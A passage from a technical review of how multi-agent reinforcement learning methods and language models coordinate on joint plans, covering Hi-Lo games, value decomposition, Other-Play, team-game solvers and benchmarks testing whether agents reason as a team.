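which simplifies to q > 1/(2 + e^β). At β = 0 this is the familiar one third. At β = 2 it is about 0.11, and it approaches zero as β grows. Rescaling the rewards now matters, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling β. On cooperative benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report more reliable coordination than with either risk-neutral learners or older optimistic methods. Their recursion for decentralised agents assumes that the environment's response to the agents' actions involves no chance, which avoids the problem of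 mistaking luck for a good plan.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses cautious agents instead of optimistic ones. They are averse to risk and somewhat noisy, which leaves a single equilibrium at every stage of the game. In a cooperative cooking game, moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as the differently trained partners they were paired with. When there is only one equilibrium, two agents can't aim for different ones, but it may not be the best one. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, caution corresponds to a negative β, which raises the threshold for Hi from one third towards one half.

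### Centralised critics

Many current methods are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how good the results will be. During training, a centralised critic can take every agent's observations as input, and often their actions too. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

A critic of this kind could learn the values of all four cells of Hi-Lo perfectly, and the agents could still settle on Lo. The actor's update averages those values over the partner's current policy, which gives the gradient 3q − 1 again. The critic's values contain the information needed for a joint plan, but the update uses them to score one agent's action at a time. Garrido-Merchán adds that a centralised critic doesn't stop the agents' joint policy from changing as they learn.

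The COMA method refines the credit each agent gets by comparing the value of its action with the average value of the actions it could have taken, while its partners' actions stay fixed. This makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its average direction. The average doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best, and (Lo, Lo) remains an equilibrium.

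### Value decomposition

In value decomposition, the designer trains an estimate of how good each combination of actions is for the team, built from a separate utility for each agent. The aim is for agents to produce the best combination by each picking the action with its own highest utility. The simplest version, VDN, adds the utilities. QMIX allows any formula in which a higher utility for one agent never lowers the team estimate.

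Neither formula can represent Hi-Lo. Under both, if Hi is better than Lo for the column agent when the row agent plays Hi, it must be at least as good as Lo when the row agent plays Lo. In Hi-Lo, Hi is better in the first case (2 rather than 0) and worse in the second (0 rather than 1). Garrido-Merchán gives a similar table, with payoffs of 8 and 0 for the two matches and −12 for a mismatch. The best-fitting sum of utilities is wrong by 8 in every cell of that table, and more data does not reduce the error.

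A wrong estimate can still rank the best cell first, depending on the data. Suppose VDN fits its sum by least squares to games in which each agent independently chooses Hi with probability q. The utilities then reflect the average result of each action, 2q for Hi and 1 − q for Lo, so Hi ranks first only if q is above one third. In the climbing game, data from random play leads VDN to (C, C). Value decomposition evaluates the group's combinations of actions, but its simplest form has the same threshold as independent learners. Newer architectures such as QTRAN and QPLEX relax the restriction on how utilities combine. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead changes the data, using optimistic estimates to steer agents towards promising actions while they explore. Its stated drawbacks are that it assumes a fully common reward and can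 be unstable early in training.

### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the optimist's maximum into an actor-critic method. A centralised critic learns the value of every combination of actions. When an agent updates its policy, it assumes that its partners will respond to its action in whatever way is best for that agent. The method is meant for no-conflict games, in which all agents agree on the best outcome but may rank the others differently.

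In their example, a Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if neither does. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. With a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag is worth 2 on average and the alternative 2.5, so ordinary learners gradually shift away from hunting stag. Under the new assumption, the values are 4 and 3 regardless of what the partner actually does.

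They compared the method with others on the climbing game, a three-agent version of it, and another game from Claus and Boutilier, the penalty game. The penalty game has two equally good plans worth 10, and aiming for different ones costs 100. The table shows which methods found a best plan:

| Method | Climbing, two agents | Climbing, three agents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Actor-Critic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
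| Friend-Q (joint values with the same maximum, no separate policy) | Yes | Yes | No |
| QPLEX | Yes | No | Yes |
| MAA2C and MAPPO (centralised critics) | No | No | Yes |

Friend-Q failed in the penalty game because its agents sometimes aimed for different plans. Pareto Actor-Critic avoids this because its agents also learn policies, which can converge on one of the two plans. In a foraging task where two agents had to pick up food at the same time and lost 0.6 in reward for a failed attempt, Pareto Actor-Critic received close to the maximum reward of 1, while the seven established methods received little or none.

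The optimistic assumption works only when the same outcome is best for every agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish optimist expects 4 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Friend-Q does defect. Kant-Q maximises only over the combinations in which everyone acts alike. This excludes the outcome in which the agent exploits its partner, so the best remaining outcome is joint cooperation.

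The number of combinations to compare rises quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations at every step. Christianos and colleagues tried a critic that needs less computation because it adds up values for pairs of agents, but it missed the best combination in the three-agent climbing game, where the reward depends on all three agents' actions at once.

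In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models write policies as computer programs. In one run, which the paper prints in full, both programs choose the 11-point action in the climbing game. According to the comments in each program, this action is the best response to a partner that has already committed to it. A benefactor who knew her partner's choice would reason the same way.

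## Artificial agents that work out a joint plan

Agents can learn an excellent joint plan in training and then carry it out without considering it. Each agent takes the action its policy gives for its observations, much as Winks might pass left because a coach has drilled him to. A team reasoner, by contrast, compares the group's options when she has to act, and then picks out her own part. Control theorists and cognitive scientists have both designed agents that do something close to this. Other researchers have tried to train agents that fit in with partners they have never met, which raises the same problems.

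### A coordinator who knows only what everybody knows

Planning for a group gets harder when its members know different things. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, handle this by imagining a coordinator who knows only the information that all the members share. The right action for a member may depend on something only that member can see, so the coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule with an action for every private observation the member might make.

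In their smallest example, two controllers see a common signal, which is 0 or 1. Each also sees a private signal, again 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions.

1. A full strategy for one controller needs an action for each of the four combinations of signals. That makes 2⁴ = 16 strategies each, and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare.
2. The coordinator sees the common signal first, so a prescription only has to cover the two values of the private signal. Each controller has 2² = 4 possible prescriptions, and the pair has 16.
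3. The coordinator compares 16 pairs for a common signal of 0 and another 16 for a common signal of 1, or 32 in all.

This shortcut still achieves the minimum expected cost, because the expected cost is the sum of two parts, one for each value of the common signal, and the coordinator can minimise each part separately.

When the members act repeatedly, the coordinator also keeps a running estimate of what each of them privately knows. If two card players have a prescription to bet on a high card and pass on a low one, a pass reveals a low card to anyone who knows the prescription. As *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out, such inferences depend on the strategies the players have agreed on.

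Nayyar and colleagues prove that the members can carry out any of the coordinator's strategies without an actual coordinator, at the same expected cost. Each member has the common information, so each can work out all the prescriptions and then apply her own. This is nearly Bacharach's protocol, with private observations added. It can also represent his unreliable teams if whether a member identifies with the group is treated as one of her private observations, and her action is fixed when she doesn't. In Hi-Lo nobody has private information, so the coordinator compares the four cells and picks (Hi, Hi).

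Whether the agents themselves reason as a team depends on who does this calculation, and when. If a designer does it beforehand, the agents only follow instructions. But in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019), the planning for this "virtual coordinator" happens while the agents act. This is team reasoning in most of the ways that matter, because the unit is the whole group, the objective is the group's, and no member needs to predict separately what the others will choose.

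Working out a joint plan requires a lot of common knowledge, though. The members must share a model of the situation, an objective and a record of what they have all seen. They must also break ties in the same way, because two members who calculate separately could otherwise choose different but equally good plans. Copies of one program meet these conditions easily, but programs from different companies may not.

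### Teams with an opponent

The same idea works for a team that faces an opponent. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games*, study games such as bridge, or poker with two players colluding against a third. The team members have identical payoffs and can agree on a strategy before the game, but they can't communicate during it. The opponent gains whatever the team loses.

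The agreement is valuable because teammates need to predict each other's choices while keeping their opponent from predicting them. Suppose a single defender must guess whether Winks and Kane will attack down the left or the right. They score if they choose the same side and the defender chooses the other. If each tosses his own coin, they match half the time and the defender is wrong in half of those cases, so they score one time in four. No other way of randomising separately does better. If they toss one coin together before kick-off, they always match and score half the time. The result of that toss has to be common knowledge between them and hidden from the defender.

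Carminati and colleagues replace the team with one coordinator, who prescribes an action for every hand a member might hold. They prove that the equilibria of the resulting two-player game correspond to the best jointly randomised plans for the original team. Methods developed for two-player poker then apply to teams.

Planning with prescriptions makes the game tree large, because a member who might hold any of eight cards and has two actions has 2⁸ = 256 possible prescriptions. In a simple poker game with two colluders, one of the more compact game trees has 4,108 nodes when the deck has three ranks, about 7 million with six ranks and 488 million with eight. Discarding the prescriptions that give the same action for every card made the trees much smaller. It lowered the team's expected winnings by only 0.086 on average, but in one game the winnings fell from 0.952 to 0.586.

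A newer method shows where the difficulty comes from. In Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, the size of the problem is at most proportional to

N × (b + 1)^(k + 1)

where N is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of options at any decision, and k measures how much the teammates know that they don't share. With two options per decision, each unit added to k triples this limit. They prove that the limit is essentially the best possible under a standard assumption about hard problems. Thinking as a team is therefore cheap when the members know the same things and can become hopelessly expensive when they don't.

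Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, had reported a conversion that needs much less computation. Their coordinator stands for one member at a time and knows only that member's cards. The method was 168 to 694 times faster than earlier ones on four small poker games, and they describe the growth in size as constant instead of exponential. That can't be true of every team game, at least if the converted game is exactly equivalent and ordinary two-player methods still solve it. It would give a fast general solution to an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows of one for any such problem.

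All these methods also require the team members to want the same thing. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) relaxes this requirement and finds that the team can still count as a single player if each member's gain from leaving the plan is proportional to the team's gain. Winks would not meet this condition if shooting benefited him but hurt the team.

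### Imagining a "we"

Cognitive scientists have instead approached joint planning by trying to describe how people do it. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) had pairs of people move circles around a small grid. A player loses a point for each move and gets 10 for reaching the square of her own colour. The round ends as soon as either player reaches her square, so both get the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn.

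In their model, a cooperating player does the following:

1. She imagines a group-agent that controls both players and values w × player 1's utility + (1 − w) × player 2's utility.
2. She works out how good each pair of moves would be for this group-agent, including what should happen afterwards.
3. She gives each pair a probability proportional to e^(β × value). They set β to 4, which strongly favours the best pair.
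4. She adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given move of her own, and uses the totals to choose her move.

This is a deliberate model of agency transformation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Sugden for the idea of a group-agent, and contrast their account with theories of social preference, in which each agent plans individually to maximise the joint utility. They add that the group-agent doesn't actually exist, and that each player simulates it.

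The model also nearly solves Hi-Lo. With β = 4 and equal weights, the group-agent puts a weight of e⁸ ≈ 2,981 on (Hi, Hi), e⁴ ≈ 55 on (Lo, Lo) and 1 on each mismatch. Each player therefore chooses Hi 98.2 per cent of the time, whatever she expects of her partner. Step 4 makes mismatches more common because the two players draw their moves separately. They mismatch 3.6 per cent of the time, whereas a real group-agent would mismatch about once in 1,500 plays.

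Step 4 causes far more trouble when two plans are equally good. If the players can pass each other clockwise or anticlockwise, the group-agent values both plans equally, and each player in effect independently picks one at random. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two remedies that depend on experience. First, players give extra value to joint moves that have worked before, so a lucky clockwise pass makes the next one more likely. Second, when one player has to take a longer route, earning 7 while the other earns 9, an unequal w determines who takes it. Two players who each think they deserve the larger w will at first wait for each other to take the longer route, but they revise w after every round and gradually come to agree.

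The full model also has a competitive mode, and each player infers the other's mode from their moves. Its predictions of how often pairs of people would cooperate had correlations of 0.96 or 0.97 with the actual rates in all four environments, each with about 50 pairs playing 30 rounds. For a version that always cooperated, the correlation was 0.91 in one coordination game and about zero in one of the social dilemmas. People apparently switch between something like the two modes, but the results are weaker evidence that the cooperative mode is team reasoning, because the comparison didn't include Bacharach's benefactors.

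Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) call this approach the Imagined We in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*. On their account, each agent takes a bird's-eye view of the task and works out what a single mind directing everybody would believe, want and intend. The imagined mind may use only common ground, information that is public among the agents.

They describe 2020 work by Ning Tang's group (Tang, Stacy and three colleagues) in which agents use each other's actions to settle on one of many possible goals, even when they see those actions imperfectly. *Interactive inference* (2022) has a related model in which two agents must both press a red button or both press a blue one. Each agent infers the joint goal from the other's movements and moves in a way that makes its own intention easy to read.

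The restriction to public information helps the agents agree on a goal. Suppose an agent steps towards red 90 per cent of the time if red is "our" goal, and 10 per cent of the time if blue is. One agent steps towards red and the other towards blue. If each learns only from its partner's step, each becomes 90 per cent sure of its partner's goal and switches to it, like two people dodging each other in a corridor. An agent with a bird's-eye view counts both steps, which cancel out, so it stays undecided and tries again. Once both happen to step the same way, each is almost 99 per cent sure of the goal.

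Stacy and colleagues apply the idea to ambiguous signals. A signaller knows which of several objects is the target, and both players get 8 points if either reaches it, minus 1 for every step. She can walk to it herself or name one feature, such as "red". If she says "red" when there are two red objects and one is right beside her, her partner can infer that she means the other, because she would have walked to the near one herself. With nine objects, the Imagined We agents earned 71.5 per cent of what a central controller with perfect information would have earned. The figure was 3.7 per cent for agents that considered why she chose the word but ignored how the work should be divided, and 19.4 per cent for agents that considered only the division of work.

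The simulated partners share the same model of the task and of each other. Because they already reason the same way, they only have to agree on the facts of a particular situation.

### Ten levers and a stranger

Agents from separate training runs don't have that advantage. Getting them to cooperate when they first meet is the problem of zero-shot coordination. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), each agent trains without contact with the others, and the test is cross-play, in which agents from different runs play together.

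Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game similar to Schelling's game with three tens and a nine. Two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself (self-play) soon settles on one of the levers with a payoff of 1. An agent from another training run probably settles on a different one, and the two match one time in nine.

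| Training method | Reward with its training partner | Reward with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-Play changes the training by randomly relabeling the levers for each player in every episode, swapping only those that are interchangeable. If an agent always pulls "lever 3", its partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine, so the agent earns only 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever isn't interchangeable with any other, so its label never changes and two agents can choose it reliably.

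As with Schelling's cards, the result is a Hi-Lo game, with the odd lever (0.9) as Hi and any of the others (0.11) as Lo. Lo is still an equilibrium. An agent does better with the odd lever only if its partner chooses it with probability above 1/9.1, or about 11 per cent, and a partner who pulls levers at random chooses it 10 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues report that their Other-Play agents learned to pull the odd lever over 30 runs. But the new objective only determines which solution is best, and a learner that starts with exactly equal odds on every lever and follows the gradient would drift away from that solution.

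The designers do the team reasoning here, and the finished agent pulls the lever it was trained to pull without asking what "we" should do. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who will build agents for games they don't yet know, and ask which learning rule they should all adopt. They argue that if levers have no names, any rule must be equally likely to produce each relabelled version of a policy, and that Other-Play finds the best policy under this constraint. No designer can then gain by being the only one to switch rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls this proof informal and restates the problem more carefully as one of recommending an algorithm for games without labels.

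Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a harder test. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give limited hints to help the team play its cards in order. The maximum score is 25 points. Hu and colleagues treated the colours of the cards as interchangeable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
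| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One standard agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run read it as "play your second card". Other-Play rules out conventions that depend on a particular colour, but one Other-Play agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Training the agents to predict whether a card was playable helped even more than Other-Play, so removing arbitrary conventions solved only part of the problem. Twenty members of a board game club scored 15.75 on average with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

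*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that the best cross-play scores in Hanabi, above 24, now come from ordinary independent learning with an unusually large reward for acting unpredictably during training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether Other-Play still works when agents are programmed differently. They built 22 versions, kept the 11 that played well enough with themselves, and tested them on Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is reassuring, but all 11 versions used Other-Play and the same basic learning algorithm, so the designers would still have to agree on those.

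Other-Play also doesn't help when every option has an equivalent. With ten levers that each give a reward of 1 when both agents choose it, its best expected reward is 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore gives agents an extra cue: what they are both attending to at that moment. Two people do something similar when they both glance at the same door.

### Language models and their "natural" conventions

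Language models can reason about a new partner on the spot, in words, without any training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested how well they do it. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove the wall. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

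The pair would earn 10 whether they agreed that "on" meant cat or that it meant dog. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. If r is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling earns 10r − 10(1 − r) on average, which is more than 5 only if r is above three quarters. If Bob is a stranger and the two codes are equally good, r is about one half, so Alice should remove the wall.

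Most of the models didn't take this view. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither code was better but still chose "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Both were aiming for the best outcome for the pair, but two plans were tied for best, and team reasoning doesn't determine which to choose.

More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. However, GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

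Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse, even though a copy should find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but did so only about 5 per cent of the time when told its partner was a copy. Otherwise it turned on the light for both cats and dogs, which gave Bob no information.

Hayler and colleagues also tried a game much closer to Hi-Lo, in which the models wrote programs to choose a lever. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the plan with the highest payoff in this and similar games. Following the arrow works well if everyone does it, so the problem was that the models did not know which principle their partner would use.

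The proposed remedy is to put a short statement of shared principles in every model's instructions, for example that a model should avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. Models given this statement consistently removed the wall and earned their 5. The approach resembles the designers' agreement to use Other-Play, except that the agents apply the principle themselves as they act. The principle can also make models too cautious. In a ten-round version, a pair could try out a code, see whether it worked and then earn 10 in each remaining round, but models with the principle kept paying for the safe option.

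## Tests of which transformation an agent has undergone

A language model may remove the wall because it has compared the pair's plans, or only because its instructions favour caution. To find out which, a tester needs games in which different kinds of agent would choose differently. The table gives predictions for four kinds of agent, all trained on a Hi-Lo game in which matching on Left pays 2 and matching on Right pays 1. In the last column, Left is again the better match, but the partner identifies with the pair only half the time (ω = 0.5) and otherwise plays Right.

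| Agent | Hi-Lo as trained | High prize moved to Right | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hi-Lo with unreliable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish best-replier | Left, if it expects Left | Right, if it expects Right | Defect | Left, if it expects Left |
| Benefactor | Left, if it expects Left | Right, if it expects Right | Cooperate | Left, if it expects Left |
| Circumspect team reasoner | Left | Right | Cooperate | Right |
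| Trained habit | Left | Left | Repeat what it learned | Left |

Here, an agent "expects" the better match if it gives that match a probability above one third. The benefactor and the team reasoner both want the highest average payoff for the pair. In the first three games, the team reasoner trusts its partner to follow the plan.

An agent's choice of Left in the familiar game is almost no evidence of which transformation it has undergone, because all four agents choose Left once the two best-repliers have learned to expect Left.

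Moving the prize is more useful, if the agent can see the new payoffs before it acts. Switching to Right without retraining shows that the agent isn't just repeating an action, but it may still be following a simple learned rule, such as "go for the biggest number", if it trained on many games with the prize in different places. Schelling's cards would expose that rule, because it would pick a ten when the best plan is the nine. Staying with Left is harder to interpret, because a best-replier should also stay if it thinks its partner will. The tester should therefore make sure both players know that the prize has moved.

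The Prisoner's Dilemma can test what an agent wants, but not whether it decides as an individual or as part of a team. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, defecting is evidence that an agent is neither a benefactor nor a team reasoner, but cooperating is consistent with either. Cooperating could also be a habit, as in a copied policy that learned to cooperate from selfish rewards.

With unreliable partners, Right is the better plan for the pair even though matching on Left has the higher payoff, so choosing Left is evidence against circumspect team reasoning. Setting ω at 0.4 would make a better test than 0.5, because at 0.5 a team reasoner who evaluates the plans after identifying with the pair is indifferent between them. At 0.4, a team reasoner prefers Right no matter when it evaluates the plans, while a benefactor who expects identifying partners to play Left still plays Left.

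Choosing Right is consistent with team reasoning, but also with being a pessimistic benefactor who expects even identifying partners to play Right. Raising ω to 0.9 distinguishes the two because only the team reasoner switches to Left. But a benefactor who thinks identifying partners are equally likely to play either action also switches, because its expected probability of Left rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

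No value of ω completely separates team reasoners from benefactors. Bacharach proved that the best team plan is always an equilibrium among benefactors, so a benefactor with certain expectations would make the same choice as a team reasoner. Asking the agents what they expect doesn't help much either, because a team reasoner also expects its teammates to follow the plan. Choices can therefore be evidence against team reasoning but can't establish it, as experimenters have also found with people.

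### Unfamiliar partners

Most existing evaluations change the partner rather than the payoffs. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of over 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios. Designers can train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but the agents first meet a scenario's other players during the test. The trained agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

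One of the environments, Rationalizable Coordination, is a Hi-Lo game with three options, in which matching pays 1, 2 or 3. In three of its scenarios, a single trained agent joins seven strangers who typically choose the same option, worth 1, 2 or 3 depending on the scenario. An agent that always goes for the best option will do well only when the strangers' option is worth 3, so comparing the three scores is a good test for that habit. The comparison doesn't separate the other three agents, because the right choice is always to join the majority, even when, as Agapiou and colleagues put it, the convention is "deeply irrational". A circumspect team reasoner would join too, once it saw that nobody else was following the best plan.

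Agents trained on shared rewards did worse in the tests on average than agents trained on their own rewards, but better in Cleanup and in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. One likely reason for the lower average is that a shared reward makes it harder for a learner to tell which of its own actions helped.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents for situations such as haggling, organising a strike and choosing a pub with friends. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Every agent had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Several participants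 reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios.

Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with teammates it has never met, often measures how well the agent replies to each of them. *JaxAHT* (2026) provides teammates from reinforcement learning, hand-written rules and records of human play. For most of them, it estimates the highest achievable return by training other agents as best replies. An agent that reached this return with every teammate would be an excellent best-replier, whether or not it ever thought about a joint plan. Current agents can fall well short of that return. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that agents designed to adapt from the history of play without further training improved little during a test, even with teammates trained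 by reinforcement learning.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) comes closer to testing joint planning. Some of its test partners follow one fixed convention, while others have learned to adapt to several. The agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow, and could then steer the pair towards the best of them. Bacharach's restricted team reasoner would do this, but so would a selfish agent that looked far enough ahead.

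A poor score may have nothing to do with teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) controls for this by running each task in three versions: with the model alone and given all the facts, with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and with a teammate who causes a problem, such as withholding a key fact. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. The same control would be easy to add to Hi-Lo by having the agent choose for both players. If it can't pick the best cell then, its failure isn't due to poor teamwork.

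### What cross-play can show

A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play reveals private conventions, as it did in Hanabi. A small drop is less informative because the agents may share a convention.

Both kinds of result appear in a simple card game, Tiny Hanabi, for which Hayler and colleagues had language models write policies. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and signals which by choosing an action, and the second player responds. In one version, two opposite codes are equally good. The models' policies worked together almost perfectly in this version because they used alphabetical order, with A for 1 and C for 2. In the original version, only the reverse code is optimal. Agents that compared joint plans should find the original easier, since there is no tie to break, but the policies scored lower in cross-play because alphabetical order competed with the best plan. Changing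 the game in this way is close to moving the prize, and the result suggests that the models brought a habit from ordinary language.

The same models did much better in another game. Alice can see whether Bob's lever would release a trampoline or a tiger, but Bob sees only whether she jumps. If she jumps only for the trampoline, Bob can treat her jump as a signal to pull the lever. Never jumping and never pulling is also an equilibrium, and standard learning methods such as QMIX usually get stuck there. Several language models found the better plan, apparently by considering changes to both players' actions at once.

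This is some of the best evidence that language models can compare joint plans. But each model had to write a policy for both players, so the task made the pair the unit of agency. A model that plays only Alice might reason differently.

Researchers also commonly use cross-play in place of tests with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that they rarely check whether cross-play predicts how well agents work with humans, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to test this.

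### Batteries of games for language models

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models one-shot games with no communication. They told each model to maximise its own reward, and said that the other players were running the same model. They rotated the action labels so that a model that always chose the first option would not appear to coordinate. On their scoring scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

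In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish best-replier would score 0. They did far worse when the two players had to choose different actions, and several scored below −0.5.

This pattern fits Krueger's evidential reasoning better than team reasoning. A model that expects its copy to do as it does has a selfish reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no way to choose a different action from its copy. When the copies need to choose different actions, a team reasoner would also face a tie, between two equally good ways of splitting up. If it noticed the tie, it could randomise, which would bring its score to about 0, whereas a score below −0.5 means the copies often chose the same action.

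The smaller models also played games between two teams of two or three agents each. In the coordination games with two actions, the best score was 0.13. One of the models that tied for that score fell to −0.12 with three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two strongest models on these games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether those models would coordinate in larger groups.

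Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models on six games, usually with two groups of five agents. Two of the games make a useful comparison:

- In the weakest-link game, here with efforts from 0 to 10, any common level of effort is an equilibrium, and 10 is the best for everyone. Play was close to the best outcome in 64 per cent of cases.
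- In the common-pool game, ten agents can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The game triples whatever is left and divides it equally. Taking a token gains an agent 0.7 but lowers the total by 2. Play was close to the best outcome in only 0.5 per cent of cases.

A benefactor who wants the highest total should take nothing from the pool, whatever the others do. Selfish agents that expect high effort from one another would choose 10 in the weakest-link game and still take tokens from the pool. The results look more like selfishness with optimistic expectations than like a general concern for the group, though a high score in the weakest-link game alone could have suggested such concern.

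The games were still useful for predicting teamwork. When Kumar and colleagues had teams of models analyse scientific data on a shared budget, models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game produced more accurate reports. The association remained after the researchers controlled for general ability. This association may be all an employer of such agents needs to know, but it doesn't show how the agents decide.

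*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used more than 20 models to repeat Bardsley and colleagues' comparison of picking, guessing and coordinating. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models that already match when only picking may be able to coordinate without reasoning about a partner. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

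### Looking inside the agent

Since a team reasoner and a benefactor can make the same choices, researchers might distinguish them by whether the agent represents its partner's action as an event to predict, as a benefactor does, or as part of a plan still to be chosen, as a team reasoner does.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues used probes in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) to study agents that made soup with partners whose speeds at two tasks varied. Each agent shared a reward with its partner and could decide which task the partner worked on. Probes recovered the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. They were significantly less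 accurate for agents that could not choose their partner's task.

In this kitchen, the agent chooses its partner's task, so it does part of what a team reasoner does. But the partner only follows orders, and a selfish agent with a common reward would also want to know which task its partner was faster at.

Probes can show that an agent's internal activity contains certain information, but not that the agent uses it. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for use in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* by editing the internal activity of three driving models. They changed a model's prediction of where another car would go and checked whether its plan for its own car changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. In these cases the other car was an event to predict, and the plan depended on the prediction, as it should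 in a best-replier.

The same technique could separate the two ways of deciding in Hi-Lo. Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose Hi and chooses Hi itself. There are two edits to try:

1. Change the prediction to Lo and leave the payoffs alone. A benefactor switches to Lo. A team reasoner stays with Hi, unless the edit also convinces it that its partner has stopped identifying with the pair.
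2. Keep the prediction at Hi and raise the represented value of (Lo, Lo) from 1 to 3. A benefactor still compares 2 with 0 and stays with Hi. A team reasoner now finds (Lo, Lo) the better plan and switches.

This test would be difficult to carry out because the researcher would have to find separate representations of the prediction and the payoffs, and a network may not keep them separate. Jeon and colleagues also measured the change in the car's plan with another probe, not by letting the car drive. More than a third of their edits had no effect on the plan. Such a failure could mean that the agent doesn't use the prediction, or that the edit missed the part of the network that matters.

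An agent's actions can be hard to predict even from its plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to predict an agent's next ten actions from its internal state, and explains that a probe can't simply extract them from the plan because it is usually unclear which of several planned paths the agent will take.

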